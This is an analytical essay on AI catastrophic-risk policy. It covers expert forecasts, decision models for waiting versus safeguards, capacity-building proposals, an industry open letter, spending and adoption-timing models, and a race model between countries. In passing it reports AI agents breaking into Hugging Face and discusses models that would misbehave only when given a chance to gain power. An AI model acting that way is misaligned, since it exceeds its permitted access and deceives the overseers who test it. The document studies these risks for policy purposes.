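Many prominent warnings after the break-in came from people who already took the danger seriously. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the industry of racing towards superintelligence without regard for the stakes (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, responded that present models pose little risk but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

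Christiano came closest to announcing a change of mind. He now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He had studied the risk for years and mainly changed his view of its timing.

Sceptics have shown little sign of a similar change of view. Klainerman was still questioning predictions of doom in October, and the Breakthrough Journal's writers remained sceptical after the break-in. These are only two examples, and other sceptics may have changed their minds without publishing anything.

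The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% ruled it out. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. These figures include no earlier answers from the same people, so they can't show how the incidents affected researchers' views.

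The institute's panel could provide that comparison. It answered questions about catastrophe in May and June, just before the break-in, but the institute planned to ask about the benefits of AI next. The most direct way to find out whether the incidents changed sceptics' estimates would be to repeat the catastrophe questions and report separately on the people who had given low figures. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides thought they would learn a great deal from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so a few well-known sceptics changing theirs might influence others more than another incident would.

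### Waiting for an imperfect test

Suppose the planner in the launch example can wait only for a test that catches a harmful technology with probability q and never raises a false alarm. If the technology passes, the planner launches it without the safeguard. When the chance of harm is p, waiting is worth

30(1 − p) − 150p(1 − q).

| Course | Chance of harm 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 22 | 4 |
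| Launch now with the safeguard | 29 | 20 |
| Wait, q = 100% | 27 | 24 |
| Wait, q = 90% | 25.5 | 21 |
| Wait, q = 70% | 22.5 | 15 |
| Wait, q = 50% | 19.5 | 9 |

At a 10% chance of harm, waiting is worth 12 + 15q, so it beats an immediate launch without the safeguard only if q exceeds two thirds. An immediate launch with the safeguard beats both, however good the test is. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is worth −6 + 30q. It then beats an immediate launch without the safeguard if q exceeds one third, but beats one with the safeguard only if q exceeds about 87%. That last threshold falls to about 81% if the planner can also add the safeguard to a late launch at the same cost.

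Late results have the same effect as a weaker test. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the test catches 90% of harmful technologies, but it has only a 70% chance of finishing in time, and the planner launches anyway if it doesn't. The test then catches only 63% of harmful technologies before launch. Waiting beats launching immediately only if this share, q, exceeds two thirds. Ambiguous results can be just as damaging. If the test also flags a tenth of harmless technologies as harmful, q has to exceed about 85%.

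Nobody can measure q directly for advanced AI, because that would require a set of AI systems already known to be catastrophically harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to q as well as p. Someone who thinks waiting will settle the matter should be able to name the test, explain why it would detect a dangerous system, and say when the result will be ready.

A poor test can make agreement easier. With a perfect test and forecasts of 1% and 20%, the safeguard is neither forecaster's first choice. If q is only 80%, the forecaster at 20% values waiting at 18 and the safeguard at 20, and so prefers the safeguard. The forecaster at 1% still thinks it wastes 1.1, but that is a small loss to accept for an agreement. This result depends on how well the safeguard works. If it cuts the loss only from 150 to 120, it is worth 8 at a 20% chance of harm, and waiting is better once q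 exceeds about 47%.

Weak evidence does not justify launching something that already looks very dangerous. At a 50% chance of harm, launching without safeguards loses 50 on average and launching with them loses 7, so a planner with no useful test should not launch.

Regulators who allow a launch and plan to step in later also depend on timely evidence. If the chance of harm is 10%, allowing a plain launch is better than requiring the safeguard from the start only if the regulator has more than about a 47% chance of detecting the harm and stopping it before the loss of 150. If the chance of harm is 20%, that threshold rises to about 53%. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 1% can allow the plain launch, but one who puts it at 10% or more and doubts that the evidence will come in time should require the safeguard now.

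## What to buy first against AI risk, and how much

Governments that can't count on timely evidence about AI have to take some protective steps before the evidence arrives. Money, expert staff and legislative time are limited, so they also have to decide which steps to take first. They can sort the steps by how much they would lose by taking each one if the risk proved small, how long it takes to put in place, and whether it gives them more options later.

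Lead time matters most when a measure is cheap. A government loses little by waiting for a warning if it can put the measure in place within weeks, but a measure that takes four years to work could be useless if the government waits. An expensive measure needs stronger evidence, unless the government would lose an important option without it.

### Six early measures

Nobody has measured most of the lead times below, so these are rough judgements.

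| Measure | Cost if the risk proves small | Lead time | Later choice it widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Very low | Months, once a law passes | Writing rules that fit the facts |
| Whistleblower protection | Very low | Months, once a law passes | Acting on dangers a company hides |
| State testing capacity | Moderate | Years | Checking a model before release |
| Security for model weights | Moderate to high | Years | Holding a dangerous model back |
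| Safety research | Moderate | Years, and uncertain | Using safeguards that work |
| Tools for verifying a slowdown | Low to moderate | Years | Slowing down together |

Reporting duties are the easiest to justify. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety-test results and their precautions against theft to the US Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Officials also need practice to read such reports well, which is a reason to start requiring them before they contain anything alarming.

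Whistleblower protection matters because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if assessing or managing those risks is their job. A bill in the US Senate would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger. Its main drawback would be some frivolous lawsuits.

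Government testing capacity takes longer to build because governments have to recruit scarce experts, who can earn many times more at AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Bullock (2026). Winter and Bullock suggest that the United States could also keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A company that finds its new model dangerous can delay the release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Writing standards is cheap, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service would cost companies far more. Justifying that level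 of security therefore takes a higher estimate of the danger than justifying a reporting duty, although companies also have commercial reasons to prevent theft.

Safety research has the least certain lead time. Some of it is useful even if the catastrophic risk is small, since customers also want models that reliably do what they ask. Tools that let companies and governments check whether their rivals have slowed down would cost little compared with a slowdown, but they need diplomacy as well as engineering, and governments can't speed up either very much.

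The value of one measure also depends on the others. In the launch example, suppose the chance of harm is 20% and better testing raises the share of harmful technologies caught from 50% to 90%. Waiting for the test is then worth 21 instead of 9, so the better test adds 12 for a planner with no safeguard. It adds only 1 for a planner who already has the safeguard, which is worth 20. Some measures reinforce each other instead. A test that finds a dangerous model is much more useful if the weights are secure and somebody has the power to stop the release.

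### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's name for their strategy is "radical optionality". Governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, while building up the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. This differs from simply delaying regulation, because the government spends the intervening time preparing. In the web version of the essay, Winter and Bullock list five assumptions:

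- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- How and when it will arrive, and how best to govern it, are very uncertain.
- It will eventually need some government oversight, because it will have military as well as civilian uses.
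- Governments need years to build the institutions to oversee it, so if they wait for certainty they may run out of time.

The full essay leaves out the assumption that AI's benefits will outweigh its risks. The argument works without it, since people who expect AI to do more harm than good also want a government that is able to act. But the argument depends on the assumption about lead times, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month could safely wait.

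Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would barely burden innovation, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. There is good evidence that reporting duties would be a light burden. AI companies commented on the Commerce Department's proposal without objecting to the basic idea, and the laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety policies like those they already published voluntarily. Winter and Bullock concede that audits would be a somewhat heavier burden, that reporting could become onerous, and that loosely written whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets.

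Winter and Bullock's advice on drafting laws also aims to keep choices open. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. For a similar reason, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably be slow to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with federal rules.

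They go too far in arguing that almost no amount of public money or political capital would be too much to use on keeping options open. They say that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the other 5% would justify it a thousand times over. But a 5% chance of a benefit justifies spending at most 5% of what the benefit is worth, and they don't estimate that value. Political capital is also scarce, so a government that uses it on a weak measure has less left for a strong one.

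### Objections from both sides

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with the capacity to regulate will use it too soon, on problems it only imagines. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that gathering information and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. They think the US government has already misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

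This is a fair answer for testing and reporting. Better testing may well lead to more regulation, because officials will find more problems, but that is a fault only if the problems are not real or the rules make things worse. The objection is stronger against powers to halt a company's work, which a government could use against its critics.

The opposite objection is that capacity alone is too weak, or will come too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Some state legislators think that time has come. In a 4 September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the leading companies to slow down together. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their view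 matters because Winter and Bullock's strategy relies on state laws like theirs, and they evidently don't think those laws are enough.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support building capacity anyway, since a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is right unless legislators treat building capacity as a substitute for deciding when to use it. Capacity is an option, and as with the business projects that Adner and Levinthal studied, it is worth little if nobody will exercise it. Binding rules that tighten at a set threshold are one way to address this.

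### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing.

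The AI workers who signed the open letter asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, although CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. The blogger Zvi, who supports the letter, thinks this distinction is one reason so many people could sign it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

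The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. Both could sign because the tools are worth having on either view, just as New Yorkers with different forecasts could support the same flood wall.

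The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi wrote about it and 1,324 when Willison (2026) did a few days later. Zvi quotes an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

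Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could contain AI that was improving itself. If he is right, the tools are useful only if governments use them before AI reaches that point, so governments should start building them now and decide what would make them act.

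### Charles Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how large the budget should be in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that US agencies put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over the next 20 years, removing it would be worth about 5% of GDP a year. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

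Spending will remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model in which society chooses how much to spend before a single moment of danger. It should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra safety a dollar would buy. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the remaining chance of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by current consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

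In the full model, η depends on how much society has already spent. Jones's main inputs are:

- The chance of extinction is 1% within ten years if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth 180 years of consumption today, or about 122 after allowing for age and discounting over the ten years.
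- Relative risk aversion is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

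These results appear to mix units. The model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.40 years, so the recommended programme costs nearly four times its benefit.

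The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes tenfold, first with Jones's units and then with both sides measured in years:

| Case | Jones's units | Consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| Spending a tenth as effective | 0 | 0 |
| Spending ten times as effective | 5.2% | 2.0% |

With consistent units, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. More effective spending can justify a larger budget, because the first dollar is more worthwhile, or a smaller one, because it takes fewer dollars to remove most of the removable risk.

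The zero in the first row depends heavily on Jones's guess about effectiveness. Under that guess, spending the first 0.1% of a year's GDP, about $30 billion in the United States, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk. A few cheap, well-chosen measures might remove far more.

A simpler test is to ask how much a programme must lower the risk to pay for itself. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion. The table applies this to two budgets, ignoring discounting:

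| Ten-year budget | If the risk is 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Must remove 0.03% of it | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| $3 trillion (about 1% of US GDP a year) | 88% | 9% | 0.9% |

A good testing agency might cost about $1 billion over ten years. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% could both support it, because under either estimate it would have to remove only a tiny share of the risk to justify its cost. They would probably disagree about spending 1% of GDP on safety, because under the lower estimate that spending would have to remove nearly all of the risk.

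None of this requires concern for people who don't yet exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount to spend was.

### The Economics of p(doom)

Jones takes it for granted that people will develop AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge. If AI takes over, it either kills everyone at once or serves human interests and raises growth to as much as 40% a year. If W₀ is total well-being without the takeover and W₁ is total well-being after a good one,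 the highest risk worth accepting is

p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and relative risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%, compared with 45% at a risk aversion of 1. The difference is so large because any risk aversion above 1 puts an upper limit on well-being, however much people consume, so those already close to the limit gain little from becoming far richer.

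The result also depends on where the scale of well-being begins. The model needs a level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, it would be $1 a year. If people instead consume 100 times that level, the same formula accepts much more risk:

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With consumption at 100 times the minimum |
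|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner then estimate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger. In one scenario, there is a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover and, if people survive that, another 10% chance 50 years later. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 93.9% of consumption every year forever to avoid both. If each chance is 1%, the share falls to 24.9%, so a tenfold reduction in each risk reduces the share by a factor of less than four.

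These figures are the most that complete safety could be worth, and no government can buy that. They can't be used to decide how much to spend on a research programme that might remove a twentieth of the risk. They do support Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that people spend too little on AI safety, if useful projects are available.

The cited spending figures are old. About $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. Even if spending has grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion, it is a sixtieth of that. At $1 million each, $300 billion would pay for 300,000 researchers, but nobody could train that many quickly. Most of a budget that large would have to go to computing power, security, or compensation for slower development. For research, deciding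 what a limited number of people should do first is more urgent than deciding how much to spend.

### When safety work is worth most

Work done long before a danger arrives is often wasted, because people can't yet see which problems will matter or which tools they will have. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He guessed that specific research done at the time could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

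Other work is worth more the earlier people do it, including correcting a mistaken plan, training people and improving an organisation. People recruited early can also recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on such growth could be worth ten times as much early as late. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, although he was less sure how many years that requires.

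Ord concluded that people should build up skills, money and influence first and leave most specific research until later. At the time, the median expert in a survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so he expected to have 25 years or more. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He also gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which makes postponing specific research much riskier.

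Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already given a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work is then worth less the more work the problem will receive in total. In symbols,

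value of work for early arrival ÷ value of work for late arrival = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (R₂/R₁),

where 1 stands for early arrival and 2 for late arrival. The chance of each is p, n is how well people can now tell what work will be useful, and R is the total work each problem will receive before the solution is needed.

Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for AI that arrives early, in the first 20 years, with preparing for AI that arrives late, in the next 50, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates made early arrival only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but two other factors, 1.5 and 10, favoured preparing for early arrival. Multiplying the three made extra work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival. A second model assumed that work done now attracts more work later, which favours preparing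 for late arrival, and the ratio fell to about 0.66.

He did not treat either figure as precise, and the individual estimates show why. Multiplying the lowest of the three gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150, which is more than a thousand times larger. He was more confident that both kinds of work deserve a share.

Ord now thinks governments, academics and civil society should prepare more for the early arrival of advanced AI, but that people already working on AI safety may be focusing on it too much. In an interview with Wiblin, he agreed that preparing for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio.

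Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much work should go to preparing for early AI. Suppose AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in five years and otherwise arrives in 15. Suppose also that researchers do the same amount of work each year and that each project helps in only one of the two cases. With Cotton-Barratt's median of 1.5 for n₁/n₂, they should devote about 80% of the next five years' work to early arrival. If they can see equally well what each case needs, the share falls to 60%. Both figures would be lower if preparing for late arrival attracts many new researchers, as in his second model.

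Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, so by his odds it has roughly a 4 in 5 chance of doing so in time. The same reasoning applies to training specialists for a state testing agency, who would be useful whichever danger turned out to matter.

Funders must also choose whether to spend money now or invest it for later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that they should probably spend more now, even though funding linked to effective altruism had grown by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. One of the funders the paper names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed with its parent company in November 2022 and lost the money it had planned to give later.

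## Introducing AI in steps, by one planner and among rivals

Besides paying for safety work, a society can limit the harm from a new technology by introducing it gradually. This is often the best choice for a single planner who expects to learn about the harm. Companies or countries in a race may not be able to introduce it gradually, and economists who have modelled the AI race disagree about when they can.

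### Spreading use slowly while time brings evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning. The damage grows with the technology's power, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable tool.

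Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year is reassuring. The planner's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, μ, falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, it should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss from being stuck with it after a disaster).

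As μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up, because the planner must be nearly sure the technology is safe before allowing its most dangerous uses.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at 4%. Solving the model gives the share of sectors that should have switched:

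| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster is introduced earlier but then spreads more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute the slower spread to the faster growth of its potential damage, and to the fact that a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

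This surprising result depends heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. The lasting damage is then worth about 71 times the first year's damage with growth of 2.6%, and 500 times with growth of 3.8%. If people could repair the damage within 20 years, these multiples would fall to about 17 and 20, and there would be much less reason to hold the faster technology back.

Firms that bear only part of the damage switch to the new technology too early. If a firm loses only the square root of what society loses, it counts a damage of 5 as about 2.2. In the slower-growth case, every sector then switches within about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to the public can be profitable. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector. A cruder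 rule bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, if firms ignore some of the damage and the sectors differ only in how much damage they could suffer, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation.

### Learning through use

In that model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the advice can reverse without that assumption. If harms come to light only when people use a technology, holding back also slows learning about them.

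Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses how widely to adopt the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the first-period adoption level as a fraction of full adoption, so a planner who does not adopt it at all has no chance of discovering the harm by then.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 20 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, does damage of 100. Half the adoption brings half of each. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt fully when the chance of harm was below 20% and not at all when it was above. The table shows how widely to adopt in the first period when the planner can learn, either through use or through laboratory research that is certain to reveal any harm:

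| Chance of harm | Use, can withdraw | Use, can't withdraw | Research, can withdraw | Research, can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |
| 22% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the planner can withdraw the technology, learning through use justifies full adoption until the chance of harm reaches one in three. The planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to choose well in the second. The one-in-three threshold follows from the model's payoffs, though its formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error. If the planner can't withdraw the technology, learning through use has mixed effects: an optimist who sees a 15% chance of harm becomes more cautious, and a pessimist who sees a 22% chance becomes bolder. Learning through research, by contrast, never gives the planner a reason to adopt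 sooner.

Gans mainly has in mind harms like lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. A laboratory test might well miss how a social media algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that even a small release could cause, since damage in the model is proportional to use. It is also weaker for slow harms like those of asbestos, which wide use would reveal too late.

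### Limited trials

A trial on a small group is a compromise between learning from an AI system's use and holding the system back. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) work out how large the trial should be. They assume that a large enough trial is certain to be informative and that a smaller one has some chance of it. The best size balances that chance against the expected harm to participants and others.

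For example, suppose a million people might use an AI system and a trial on 100,000 of them would certainly be informative. Suppose also that a smaller trial's chance of being informative is the square root of the fraction of 100,000 people it includes. If adding one person to the trial costs ten times what the information is worth per potential user, the trial should have 25,000 people, which gives it a 50% chance of being informative. If the cost is twenty times as much as that worth, the trial should have 6,250 people, which gives it a 25% chance.

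Unregulated developers run trials that are too large and release some products that they should withdraw, because they ignore most of the harm to other people. The usual remedy is to make them pay for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, because an optimist expects to pay little. The regulator could charge in advance and tax optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. The regulator can avoid this problem with direct rules, by capping the size of the trial, looking at the results, and then either approving the product for everyone or withdrawing it.

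Financial regulators already work somewhat like this. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed. This approach depends on being able to end the harm by withdrawing a product, which is a reasonable assumption for a service that runs on the company's own computers but not for an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

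Companies that buy AI face a similar choice. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares deploying a system now, running a pilot, and waiting for better models. Deploying brings income at once but may tie the firm to a design that ages badly. A pilot teaches the firm how to use later models and costs much less. In the table, today's models have a capability of 1 and the payoffs are in arbitrary units:

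| Expected capability next period | Share of that improvement an early system can use | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment while experimenting more. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, counts only the company's own gains and losses, so the figures don't measure public safety. But they show that a pilot is worth its cost only if its lessons still apply after the model changes.

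The models of public harm differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. If it comes with time, the planner should wait. If it comes from research, the planner should fund the research and meanwhile hold back the uses that would be hard to reverse. If it comes only from exposure, the planner should start with a group small enough to limit the damage.

For AI, the answer probably varies with the harm. Before a model is released, evaluators can test whether it would help someone make a pathogen. But researchers can learn how AI tutors affect a generation of pupils only if pupils use them. The hardest case is a model that would misbehave only when it had a real chance to gain power, because a safe trial might never give it that chance. People will learn little about any of these harms by waiting unless someone is using or studying the technology.

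### When a rival can move first

A firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the second row of Tewari's table, deploying loses 0.098 and a pilot gains 0.117. If entering the market late reduced the pilot's payoff by 0.22, the pilot would lose 0.103, and the firm would lose less by deploying immediately.

A rival can also remove the safety benefit of waiting. In the launch example with a 10% chance of harm, waiting was worth 27 and launching 22, because a planner who waited could avoid the loss of 150. If a rival will launch an equally risky version whatever the planner does, and everyone will suffer if it proves harmful, waiting is worth at most 12 and the planner should launch. The planner should also launch when the chance of harm is 50%, because launching then loses 50 on average while waiting loses at least 60.

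Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of the AI race on this idea. In the paper, first posted in December 2025, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise both countries lose D. The payoffs are:

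- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. A country prefers to be first when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π],

however large D is. But deploying brings a gain on average only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each country deploys even though its expected payoff is negative. Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is 90% likely to be safe, each country would lose 300 in the event of ruin, and the winner takes the whole prize. The region then covers prizes from about 11 to about 44. With a prize of 30, the expected payoff is −13 for being first and −30 for being second, so both countries race. If the loss from ruin is 600 instead, the payoffs fall to −43 and −60. Being first is still better by 17, and the region extends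 to prizes of about 78.

For the same reason, Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, won't slow the race by itself. It may persuade both countries that ruin would be worse than they thought (a larger D), but that doesn't change who wants to be first. It could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, because a larger D then gives each a stronger reason to get there first.

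### What the result depends on

The race in the example depends on the winner taking most of the prize. If the loser received 43% of it, countries would deploy only when the prize was above about 78, the point where their combined gains begin to exceed their combined losses. Tan therefore recommends treaties that share the benefits of AGI.

Ruin cancels out for a different reason. It has to be shared, and the country that holds back must also face the same risk of ruin as if it had gone ahead, which is true only if its rival deploys just as soon and just as carelessly. If neither country deploys, both get 0, which is much better than −13, so two countries that each trusted the other to wait would both wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly concluded in a 2025 study for RAND that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies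 that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side has to assume that the other will go on.

Even then, holding back may leave more time for safety work. If the rival needs another year and uses it to raise the chance of safety from 90% to 95%, being second means an expected loss of 0.05D instead of 0.1D. With D at 300, being second is worth −15, and the country still prefers to go first, at −13. With D at 600, being second is worth −30 and going first −43, so it holds back. A larger disaster therefore does deter a country whose restraint makes the eventual deployment safer.

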